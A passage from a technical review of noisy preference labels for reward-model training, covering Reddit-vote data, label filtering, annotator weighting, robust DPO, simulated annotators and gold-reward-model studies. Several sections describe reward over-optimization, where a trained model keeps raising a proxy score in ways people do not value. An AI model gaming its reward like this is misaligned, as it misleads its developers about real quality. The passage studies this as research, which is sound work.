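| \$100 | 76 | About 9,800 |
| \$1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 |
| \$13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested |

To test helpfulness, the researchers had each model answer 2,048 prompts from Anthropic's data. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each answer with the reply that Anthropic's annotators had preferred. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that its answer won.

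Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rate levelled off for two of the models and fell for Olmo, from 87.6% to 79.4% at the \$1,000 budget. Models trained on human data from HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained baseline up to \$1,000, then improved a lot at \$13,000, where Llama and Qwen did better than with any amount of synthetic data but Olmo did not. At every matched budget, up to \$1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data.

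SHP did worst. Its results levelled off or declined as the budget grew, and in all three model families they dropped below the untrained baseline. Anthropic's data, which resembled the test prompts most closely, ranked between SHP and HelpSteer3.

Synthetic data had an even larger advantage in summarisation. With human labels, Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 examples, and recovered only after about 6,000. With 12,000 examples, which cost \$15,600, it reached 53%, less than synthetic data achieved for a few hundred dollars. These labels came from people who had compared summaries directly, so a drop below the baseline doesn't by itself mean that the labels are bad. Spending \$13,000 on a mixture of human and synthetic data generally did worse than using the better source alone.

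Banerjee and colleagues suggest three reasons for SHP's failure. The labels come from Reddit scores, which measure more than helpfulness. The responses are forum comments, so the model learns a style that the judge doesn't reward. Models trained on SHP also varied more in answer length than any others, which suggests that their training data was less consistent.

They consider the labels the most likely cause, because cleaning the data didn't help. They had kept only pairs from four subreddits with a score ratio above 2, and only one pair per post. But these filters can't change the style of the comments, since a high-scoring comment from askphilosophy is still a forum comment. The first stage of training also uses only the preferred comments. Even if every label were correct, this stage would teach a model to write like a Reddit user, and the test then compares that model with a chatbot.

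The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of noisy labels from those of unsuitable responses. Training more models on the same SHP pairs, with the winners chosen at random, could help separate them. If those models did just as badly, the real labels would be contributing little. If they did much worse, the real labels would contain useful information, and the style of the comments would become a more likely explanation for the failure.

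The LLM judge adds some uncertainty. Two of the researchers labelled 50 of the helpfulness comparisons and agreed with each other on 80%, while the judge agreed with one on 72% and the other on 76%. That is reasonable for a judge, but 50 comparisons are too few to show whether it is biased against forum-style answers in particular. It may also be biased towards models trained on another language model's choices. Length alone can't explain the advantage of synthetic data, since the models trained on it wrote much shorter answers than those trained on human data.

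### Reddit compared with other forums

A comparison between forums avoids one of these problems, because people wrote all the forum responses. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 800,000 pairs each from Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set to predict which reply had more votes. They then tested the reward models on answers written by language models.

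| Source of training pairs | Agreement with Chatbot Arena voters | Tasks with a correct answer | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column, so the Reddit model had learned little about what Chatbot Arena's visitors prefer. The Stack Exchange model did better, even when its training pairs were all about mathematics. Votes on forum answers can therefore teach a model something about machine-written answers on other subjects, despite the difference in style. Reddit did beat Quora on the other two tests.

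Wang, Lin and colleagues did not test SHP itself. They randomly picked two replies to the same post with different net votes, and describe no rule about which reply came first, so their Reddit data would include many pairs in which the older comment won because more people had seen it. SHP's timing rule excludes those pairs, and its posts come from 18 subreddits chosen for useful answers, so it might have scored higher than 55.1%.

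They then trained larger models on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting answers with deliberate mistakes, but showed no clear improvement on tests of people's subjective preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the lack of clear improvement to style. Their models became more neutral about length and formatting during training, while some of the people and models that labelled the tests still preferred longer or richer answers.

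### Filtering the pairs

*Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* recommends training only on pairs with a high score ratio, such as 2 or more, which removes many pairs that a single vote could have reversed. It reports that a model trained on askculinary with this filter and a limit of five pairs per post was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, and no worse on the rest. The test labels also came from votes, so the model became better at predicting votes but may not have become better at recognising helpful answers.

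The ratio is also a crude measure of certainty, because a label's reliability depends on the lead in votes. The filter keeps a pair with scores of 4 and 2 but drops one with scores of 60 and 40, whose label is far more likely to be right. Requiring a minimum lead would deal with this. Neither rule removes jokes or herding, and both may keep more of the pairs with the most herding.

Removing pairs with close votes may not matter much when there is plenty of data. Wang, Lin and colleagues grouped their Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes and trained a separate model on each group. The model trained on differences of 1 or 2 votes matched the choices of Chatbot Arena voters 63.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the model trained on differences of 11 or more. But the model trained on close votes scored lower on RewardBench, at 79.9% against 85.2%. Both results come from Stack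 Exchange data, and votes there may be more reliable than on Reddit.

Using only one pair per post keeps a single comment's good or bad luck from deciding many labels and keeps a few popular threads from dominating the training. It doesn't correct the label of the pair that remains.

Another option is to remove every pair whose label conflicts with an existing reward model's preference. Wang, Lin and colleagues tried this on Quora, where it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4%, and on Stack Exchange, where it made little difference. They decided against it because the filtered data trains a new model to reproduce the old one's preferences. A model trained only on the rejected pairs matched Chatbot Arena voters' choices 37% to 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Wang, Lin and colleagues took such conflicts as a sign of genuine human preferences rather than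 noise.

That conclusion goes too far. The rejected pairs were those whose labels contradicted the reward model, so training on them would teach the opposite of the reward model's preferences even if every one of those labels was an accident. The low score therefore can't show whether the rejected labels were mistakes or minority opinions.

### More labels and better use of annotators

A single label gives little evidence about whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove this for a case in which a researcher somehow knows the true score difference $d$ and considers a flip as likely as not. Even the best possible method then misidentifies flips with probability

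$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

When two answers' scores differ by 1, 27% of people prefer the lower-scored answer. A label favoring that answer could therefore be a flip or someone's real preference. Such a label is strong evidence of a mistake only when the score difference is so large that almost everyone should prefer the higher-scored answer.

Collecting several labels for the same pair makes accidental errors easier to find and shows how divided people are, but it isn't always the best way to spend money on training data. If annotators are each right 75.5% of the time, a single label is worth about 0.26 of a perfect label by the earlier formula, and a majority vote of three is worth about 0.49. Labelling three different pairs once each would give 0.78 in total. Repeated labels are more valuable in a test set, where a wrong label makes a good model look bad.

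It is impossible to ask the original SHP voters again. Hiring annotators to label all 385,563 pairs once would cost about \$500,000 at \$1.30 each, and the new labels would reflect the annotators' preferences rather than those of Reddit users. Extra labels also can't remove a bias that the annotators share.

When annotators differ in skill, it makes sense to give the more skilled ones more weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for doing this when nobody knows the right answers, and applied it to doctors' conflicting assessments of patients. The method starts by treating the majority's answer on each item as correct. It then estimates how often each annotator makes mistakes, works out the answers again with votes weighted by those estimates, and repeats these two steps until the results stabilize.

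Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 79% of the time. The best weight for each vote is the logarithm of that annotator's odds of being right, which is 2.20 for the first annotator and 0.41 for each of the others. The first annotator then outvotes the other two combined, and accuracy rises to 90%. Crowd-BT, a related method that Luo and colleagues mention, adds a reliability estimate for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry model.

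These methods require a record of who gave each label, and the annotators must have judged enough of the same items. SHP doesn't include individual votes or voters' identities. The methods also measure an annotator's reliability by agreement with the others, which is misleading if the others share a bias. An annotator who notices a kind of mistake that most others overlook will seem unreliable, and so will one who simply wants a different kind of answer.

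### Training that expects some wrong labels

Developers can also leave the labels alone and change how the model learns from them. Robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, assumes that every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. It replaces the usual penalty, or loss, with

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{given}} - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

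$L_{\text{given}}$ is the ordinary loss for the label in the data, and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is the loss for the opposite label. Suppose the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. The ordinary loss is then 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. With a flip rate of 20%, the robust losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If A is the correct label, the data will favour A 80% of the time, so the average robust loss is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean data.

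The correction works only on average, so it can't identify which labels are wrong. It also makes training less stable as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ approaches 50%, where the formula divides by zero. The *Guide* suggests that rates between 5% and 20% cover most real datasets, but nobody knows the right value for SHP. A single rate doesn't suit SHP, because a pair with scores of 6 and 5 is much more likely to have a wrong label than one with scores of 340 and 20.

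Newer methods estimate the reliability of each label separately. Luo and colleagues' method first trains a model with ordinary DPO, then looks for labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions. It gives these labels less weight, or reverses them if the conflict is strong enough, and trains the model further. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the method's win rate didn't fall as the flip rate rose, and the method beat ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. Either the original labels already contained mistakes, or the method helps for reasons other than finding flips.

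Finding the right labels to correct is still difficult. *PLC-DPO* (2026) presents a similar method and tests it on data with 20% of the labels flipped. On average, the method gave flipped labels a 47% probability of being wrong and unflipped labels a 20% probability. Because there were four times as many unflipped labels, they accounted for more than 60% of the total when these probabilities were added up. Some of the unflipped labels may already have been wrong, since an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a separate sample of the original dataset, UltraFeedback.

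All such methods assume that the model is mostly right when it disagrees with a label. Luo and colleagues point out that their formula would work equally well if every label and every reliability estimate were reversed. The method favours the original version only because it starts from the labels as given. If a model learns to score jokes higher in the first round of training on SHP, the method may then treat the few labels that favour dull but correct instructions as mistakes.

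### Relabelling with a small model

Afzali and colleagues replace most of the human labels altogether. They train a small language model on 30% of the labels, then have it choose the winner in the remaining pairs. A larger model learns from these choices, with more weight on the ones the small model is confident about. The weight depends on the difference between the small model's scores for the two responses:

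$$\text{weight} = 2\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}} - 0.5\right)$$

A difference of 0 gives a weight of 0, so the pair has no effect, and a difference of 1 gives 0.46.

The small models matched only 63% to 69% of the human labels in Anthropic's data, yet larger models often did better when trained on the small models' labels than on the original ones. The larger models were scored by how often a separate reward model preferred their answers after preference training to their answers before it. With the Qwen models, training on the small model's labels scored 75.2% on Anthropic's combined data, against 72.7% for training on all the human labels. With two OPT models, it did worse, scoring 69.9% against 71.9%. A small model probably helps because it learns general patterns and applies them consistently, which removes many accidental labels.

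Afzali and colleagues also tested this on four SHP subreddits: askacademia, askbaking, askengineers and askphilosophy. The average score was 53.9% with the original labels, 55.8% with the small model's labels and 56.6% when they weighted those labels by confidence. The improvement is small, and for the larger of two models the weighting made results worse on askengineers and askphilosophy. The scores came from SteamSHP-Large, which was trained on SHP, so higher scores are evidence that answers became more like those Reddit users upvote, but not that people would find them more helpful.

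A small model trained on biased labels passes the bias on to the larger model. Afzali and colleagues deliberately mislabelled harmful responses as preferred, and as the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the larger model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%. Confidence weighting doesn't prevent this, because a small model can be very confident about a bias that appears consistently in its training data.

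Wang, Lin and colleagues found a use for votes that doesn't require cleaning them first. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on Stack Exchange votes and then on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs labelled by trained annotators. On a test with well-written but wrong answers, it chose the correct answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on HelpSteer2 alone. Agreement with Chatbot Arena voters rose only from 62.1% to 63.8%. The benefit was smaller when they trained on 800,000 other preference pairs after the votes, so votes seem most useful when careful labels are scarce. SHP might help less than Stack Exchange did, because the Reddit pairs performed poorly in the comparison of forums.

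## How does a model stand in for human annotators?

Testing how well a training method copes with noisy labels takes many training runs, ideally with labels whose errors are known. Human labels are too slow and expensive to collect for this, and nobody can say for certain which ones are wrong. Researchers therefore often use a simulated annotator, a model that supplies preference labels in place of people. Banerjee and colleagues tested synthetic labels meant to train the best possible model. A simulated annotator is meant to show how a method would perform with human labels, so it can be too consistent to be useful.

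Most simulators follow one of two designs. In the first, a reward model scores both responses and a program draws a label at random, with odds that depend on the scores. In the second, language models read both responses and choose one.

### Drawing labels from scores

An early example of the first design comes from Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They wanted to know whether a model can learn from fewer labels if it chooses which answers to ask about. A fixed dataset can't supply such labels, because each question depends on the replies to earlier ones. Their simulator worked like this:

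1. The researchers added a scoring layer to Google's language model Gemini Pro and trained it on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness.
2. For each prompt, a much smaller model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 candidate answers, and the learning algorithm picked two of them.
3. The simulator scored both answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the difference into a probability.
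4. A program drew a label with that probability.
5. After every 32 labels, the learner updated its own small reward model, which could influence the next choice of answers.

Suppose such a simulator scores askculinary's enzyme comment 1 point above the stain comment, which gives the enzyme comment a 73.1% chance of winning. The simulator picks a random number between 0 and 1 and labels the enzyme comment "preferred" if the number is below 0.731. If the same pair comes up again, the simulator picks a new number, so the label may change. SteamSHP could in principle do the scoring, and the labels would then imitate the preferences of Reddit's voters.

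The Gemini Pro simulator matched 75.5% of the human labels in Anthropic's helpfulness test data and 74.8% in its harmlessness data, better than the largest models Bai and colleagues had reported. Dwaracherla and colleagues made the simulator much larger than the learner because people's preferences may be more complex than a small reward model can represent, and because a simulator the same size as the learner would be too easy to copy.

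The simulator represents a pool of raters rather than one person. Two labels drawn for the same pair matched about 62% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across pairs. By the agreement bounds given earlier, a perfect learner could match at most 74.5% of such labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues consider it unlikely that one person would contradict themselves this often, so they treat each label as coming from a different rater. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a comparison made the same choice only 68% of the time, which suggests that individuals can be nearly that inconsistent.

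The simulated pool also has no individual annotators with consistent preferences. A real rater who likes short answers will tend to favour them on every question, but each simulated label is drawn independently. Dawid and Skene's method, which gives more weight to reliable annotators, would therefore have no differences in reliability to estimate.

With the best way of choosing pairs, the learner needed only about 3,000 labels to match the result of 30,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs. Several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind have since repeated the approach on a larger scale in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They built their simulator on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on its labels. For each prompt, the model generated 16 answers, and the simulator labelled the pair whose outcome was most uncertain. For a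 question about the sentiment of a comment, for example, that pair might be "positive" and "neutral" rather than two wordings of "positive".

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction in labels at one million labels, but they haven't tested this. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of \$1.30 per human label, 200,000 labels would cost \$260,000 for a single run, and the researchers developed their methods by trial and error, which takes multiple runs. The simulator that supplied the labels also computed the win rates, so the results show how many labels a model needs to score well on that simulator.

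### A pool of prompted judges

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used the second design. They gave OpenAI's models an instruction and two answers, and asked which was better. A single prompt gives much more consistent labels than a group of people, so they built a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used the older model Davinci003. The prompts differed in their format, in the examples they contained and in how many pairs the model judged at once. In one prompt they told the model to prefer long answers, and in another to prefer short ones. They also shuffled the order of the answers, because the models often chose whichever came first.

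To add random mistakes to the training labels, the program took the label from the pool half of the time and picked a winner by coin toss the other half. Half of the coin tosses give the label that the pool would have given anyway, so the procedure reverses 25% of the labels overall. It also halves the cost of labeling, since half of the pairs never reach a language model.

A thousand simulated training labels cost \$6, compared with \$300 for labels from crowdworkers. That makes them 50 times cheaper, which matches the paper's abstract, although the figure in its introduction is 45. Dubois and colleagues used the same pool without the added mistakes to evaluate finished models, at \$12 per thousand labels.

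Without the added mistakes, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, about as often as a fourth crowdworker did (66%). Both the crowdworkers and the pool tended to choose longer answers (62% of the time for crowdworkers and 64% for the pool) and answers containing lists (69% and 63%).

The researchers tested 34 candidate crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed most with the researchers' own judgments. They later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which will have made people and simulators look slightly more alike.

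### Why AlpacaFarm's labels contain deliberate mistakes

When developers train a language model to score highly with a reward model, its answers usually improve at first. After a while, over-optimization begins, and people like the answers less even though the score keeps rising, because the model is raising it in ways that people don't value.

Dubois and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained on human labels. When they trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the pattern disappeared and win rates rose throughout training. Someone relying on these clean labels would have thought it safe to optimize for much longer than it was. They would also have picked the wrong method, because with GPT-4's labels, writing 1,024 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one (best-of-1024) looked much better than the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, but PPO did better with human labels.

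The researchers suspected that inconsistent human labels had produced a worse reward model that was easier to exploit. They measured the inconsistency by comparing one label for a pair with the majority of three other labels from the same source.

| Source of labels | Mismatch with the majority of three (variance) | Over-optimization? |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
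| One GPT-4 prompt, 25% flips | Not given | Apparently, but weaker |
| Pool of 13 | 0.26 | No |
| Pool of 13, 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes |

The random flips matter much more here than the variety of annotators. But the variance figures don't justify a flip rate of 25%. The pool without flips is 0.09 less variable than people, and the pool with flips is 0.08 more variable, so neither is clearly closer. Dubois and colleagues tested rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that caused over-optimization. Since they tuned the simulator to show over-optimization, this result is not independent evidence that it resembles people.

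Their test of whether conclusions carry over from simulated annotators to people is better evidence. They trained models with several methods on simulated labels and ranked them using the pool of simulated annotators, then repeated both steps with human annotators.

| Model | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (training on the best of several answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
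| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, no preference labels | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, no preference labels | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (imitating preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The win rates differ, but the order is nearly the same. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.94 for these six models. The paper's main result, 0.98, also covers models such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT that the researchers hadn't trained, so for those models it tests only the simulated evaluation. The close match in rankings is encouraging for choosing between quite different methods, but only four of the six models used preference labels, which is too few to show that the simulator could separate two similar methods.

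The realistic simulator also worked poorly for training models. When people judged the outputs, a model trained with PPO on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% it had won before that training. A model trained on GPT-4's clean labels won 50%. Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use.

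### Matching human agreement

A researcher can adjust either design until two simulated labels agree as often as two people do. With a score gap of 1, the better answer wins with probability 0.731, so two independent draws agree

$$0.731^2 + 0.269^2 \approx 60.7\%$$

of the time. If a simulator instead has a fixed label for each pair and reverses it 25% of the time, two labels agree

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$$

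of the time. Multiplying every score gap by 1.1 would bring the first figure up to the second. Both are close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues reported between crowdworkers and researchers.

This calibration is easy to get wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) flipped 25% of the labels in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time. But two annotators who each make independent mistakes on 25% of pairs disagree on 37.5% of them. A disagreement rate of 25% corresponds to a flip rate of only about 15%. Flipping 25% still implies 62.5% agreement, which is at the noisy end of the 60% to 75% range they cite from earlier work.

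Even with the right average, the two kinds of noise fall on different pairs:

| Score gap | Probability that the better answer wins | Agreement between two draws | Agreement with 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 79.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 91.0% | 62.5% |

Suppose three-quarters of the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 0.5 and the rest have a gap of 3. Labels drawn from the scores then agree with each other 62.5% of the time overall, the same rate as with random flips. Suppose a researcher then uses each simulator to test a filter like SHP's, which drops close pairs. With labels drawn from the scores, the filter raises the share of correct labels from about 70% to 95%. With random flips, the share stays at 75%. The researcher would therefore conclude that filtering helps in the first case but not in the second, even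 though both simulators have the same agreement rate.

Human disagreement is closer to the first pattern in this respect. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. Pairs of annotators agreed 56% to 69% of the time on contested topics and more than 90% on clear ones. A reward model's scores can reproduce some of this variation, since close scores produce more disagreement. But the scores can't distinguish answers that divide people from answers that everyone finds equally good.

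Matching the human agreement rate by flipping labels at random doesn't reproduce biases that annotators share either. If people consistently choose a joke over better but duller instructions, random flips can't imitate that, because a flip is as likely to switch the label to the instructions as to the joke.

In AlpacaFarm, the majority vote of four simulated annotators differed from that of four people on 38% of pairs without label flips and 35% with them. Dubois and colleagues call this rate of disagreement "bias" and describe it as low, because one of their best GPT-4 prompts scored 33%. Part of the disagreement is human noise, since another group of four people would also have differed from the first on some pairs. The simulated pool preferred long answers about as often as people did, but not necessarily in the same pairs.

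### More detailed simulations of people

Several recent simulators add some of the missing structure. *DxHF* (2025), which tests an interface for comparing long answers, combines the two designs. A prompted language model scores each text from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and a program then draws a choice, with a setting for how consistently the simulated person picks the higher-scored text. The setting is necessary because the scores are so close together that, under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a text scored 1 would beat a text scored 0 only 73% of the time.

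Other researchers try to imitate particular people. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives a language model examples of one evaluator's earlier judgments and asks it to predict that person's next choice. Across 64 combinations of model, type of example and number of examples, this method did better than the same model without examples in 50 cases for helpfulness and 43 for harmlessness. One of the four types of example helped in all 16 cases for helpfulness and 14 of 16 for harmlessness.

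Training a simulator may work better than prompting one. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulated ratings with real users' ratings in 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. At every model size, the trained simulators' ratings correlated better with the users' ratings than the prompted simulators' did. Prompted models may be particularly prone to compressing human disagreement, a problem that the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns of in language models' judgments.

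Many experiments still use a prompted model without added noise. *PanicToCalm* (2025) used GPT-4o's preferences to train a counselling chatbot for panic attacks. GPT-4o matched the majority of three experts on 88% of 50 pairs (95% confidence interval about 76% to 94%). This is good evidence that its choices were sensible, which is what a developer training a chatbot needs, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o would disagree with itself where the experts disagreed with each other.

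A simulated annotator can be a statistical model instead of a language model. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an LLM judge can replace people, generates 600 items and annotators from probability distributions. Each simulated person can have their own bias towards certain labels. In another version, the simulated people and the LLM share a bias towards the same wrong label, so their mistakes coincide. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) makes some items ambiguous and some annotators less reliable, with separate sources of difficulty for people, for machines and for both. Simulations like these can represent nearly any pattern of mistakes, but researchers have to choose the pattern, and a realistic choice requires data from people.

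A simulation can leave out a feature of human ratings without changing the result much. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained simulated robots and similar systems from ratings of their behaviour. People often gave different ratings to behaviour that was about equally successful, whereas simulated ratings did not vary in this way. The study's method still performed only slightly differently with the two kinds of ratings. These were control tasks with a clear measure of success, so the result may not apply to judgments of text.

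### Letting a gold reward model define the truth

Some experiments go further and treat the simulator's scores as correct by definition, in which case researchers call the simulator a gold reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels and optimized language models against the proxies. At every stage, they could use the gold score to check whether the answers were really improving.

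Each such check with human judges requires buying new labels. Dubois and colleagues paid \$242 to have people evaluate one model on 805 instructions, and the win rate had a standard error of about 1.8 points. Checking five proxies at 20 stages each would cost \$24,200, and the errors would still be large enough to hide small declines.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rises and then falls along a predictable curve. For best-of-$n$, where the proxy picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, the gain in gold score is

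$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain is largest when $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, $d$ is about 3.16 and the gain falls to 1.16. The researchers proposed the formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels both reduced the decline.

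Because the gold score is known, it is also possible to reason about why it declines. If a proxy score is the gold score plus independent random error, choosing answers with high proxy scores partly means choosing answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. When the gold score and the error vary equally, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Under Gao and colleagues' assumption that scores and errors are normally distributed, this kind of error can slow progress but never reverse it. They attribute most of the decline to the proxy scoring unusual answers incorrectly. For example, a proxy that has learned to favor longer answers may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

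Later experiments keep the setup but change the models and the noise:

| Experiment | Gold model | Size of proxies | Noise in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (2022) | One, 6 billion parameters | 3 million to 3 billion | None |
| Coste and colleagues (2023) | One, 7 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | None, or 25% flips |
| Aouad and colleagues (2026) | One, 70 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | None, or drawn from scores |
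| Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) | Average of two, 8 billion each | 1 to 1.7 billion | None added |

Because the true preferences stay fixed, researchers can change only the noise and measure its effect. Coste and colleagues tested whether five proxies together are harder to exploit than one. Averaging the five scores prevented over-optimization in best-of-$n$ when the labels were clean, but not when 25% of them were flipped. Two more cautious rules still worked with the flipped labels: using the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty when the proxies disagreed.

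Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, labelled the same 300,000 pairs twice, once without noise and once by drawing from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The draws changed 33.6% of the labels, so a perfect copy of the gold model would match only 66.4% of the noisy labels. By the agreement bounds, two sets of draws would agree on between 55% and 66% of pairs. Many of the published figures for agreement between people fall in that range.

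In both cases, the best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. The fit was slightly looser with noise. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

Because a simulator's true preferences are known, researchers can also check a method's results for individual pairs and people. For one prompt, Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator chose a particular answer exactly 57.5% of the time, so they could see that one learning method's estimate ended up on the correct side of 50% and another's on the wrong side. With human raters, it would take about 170 people to tell 57.5% from an even split. *From Weights to Words* (2026) gives each synthetic participant a known set of preferences about films or moral dilemmas, adds Bradley-Terry noise to their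 choices, and tests how well its method predicts unseen choices. The study also ran experiments with people.

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described also appears with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from checklists of grading criteria, the gold score on a medical test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The paper describes this as a divergence from a reference, not as proof that people would find the answers worse.

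That caution applies to every gold model, because its mistakes count as truth. One safeguard is to use a gold model more capable than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the truth for its smaller models, but switched to the language model GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. Another safeguard is to compare several models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averaged two gold models that agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 pairs. Three LLM judges from other model families agreed with the average on 85% to 87%.

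These checks can reveal one model's peculiarities but not a preference that all of the models share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit: their setup measures the damage done when a proxy differs from the labels, but not when the labels differ from what people want. In Wang, Du and colleagues' data, for instance, the gold models chose the shorter answer in 55.6% of pairs, while AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers chose the longer one 62% of the time. Because the two groups compared different answers, these figures don't prove that their preferences differed. But if people would also have favoured longer answers in the gold models' pairs, the experiment could not show how much harm that bias does, because its labels don't contain it.

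## When is a simulated annotator the better choice for an experiment?

Whether a missing bias matters depends on whether the experiment tests a method or measures what people prefer. To test whether a reward model learns better from SHP when it trains only on pairs with a large lead in votes, a developer can pick any plausible set of preferences, treat it as the truth, generate noisy votes from it, and see which filter recovers the truth more accurately. If the developer instead wants to know whether people find short answers more helpful than long ones, a simulator can only reproduce what its makers built into it or what it learned from earlier human labels.

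A simulated annotator can be the better choice for answering questions about methods, even if human labels cost nothing, because the researcher knows which labels are wrong and can change the noise without changing anything else. It is at best a proxy when the question is about people, and researchers have to check it against people first.

Many experiments with simulated annotators involve two claims. A researcher who uses one to conclude that people will prefer the answers from a new training method is claiming that the method learns well from noisy labels and that the simulator's preferences and mistakes resemble people's. The simulation can support the first claim, but the researcher is assuming the second.

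*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three ways error-free simulated labels differ from human ones. People find it easier to compare two things than to give exact scores, they can label only a small share of the data, and they make mistakes. The researchers simulated only the mistakes. Their methods performed gradually worse as the noise increased, which gave them some confidence that the methods would work with human labels. They still named a test with people as the next step.

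Such tests have had mixed results. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), a method that had done well in simulation also beat its rivals when real users supplied the preferences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a way to learn from fewer labels by choosing which comparisons to request. Its main experiments used control tasks rather than text, and the simulated labels always favoured the behaviour with the higher true reward. With labels from crowdworkers instead, none of the methods tested did better by choosing comparisons than by taking them at random. The researchers suspect this is because the crowdworkers wanted different things, whereas their method assumes a single annotator.

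Dwaracherla and colleagues found that their learner needed far fewer labels when it chose which answers to compare. Conflicting preferences might also reduce that advantage, since all of their simulated labels came from one set of scores.

### How many comparisons noise costs

Suppose a new model's answer really is better than the old model's on 53% of prompts, and each comparison identifies the better answer without error. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test. The number of comparisons needed is about

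$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

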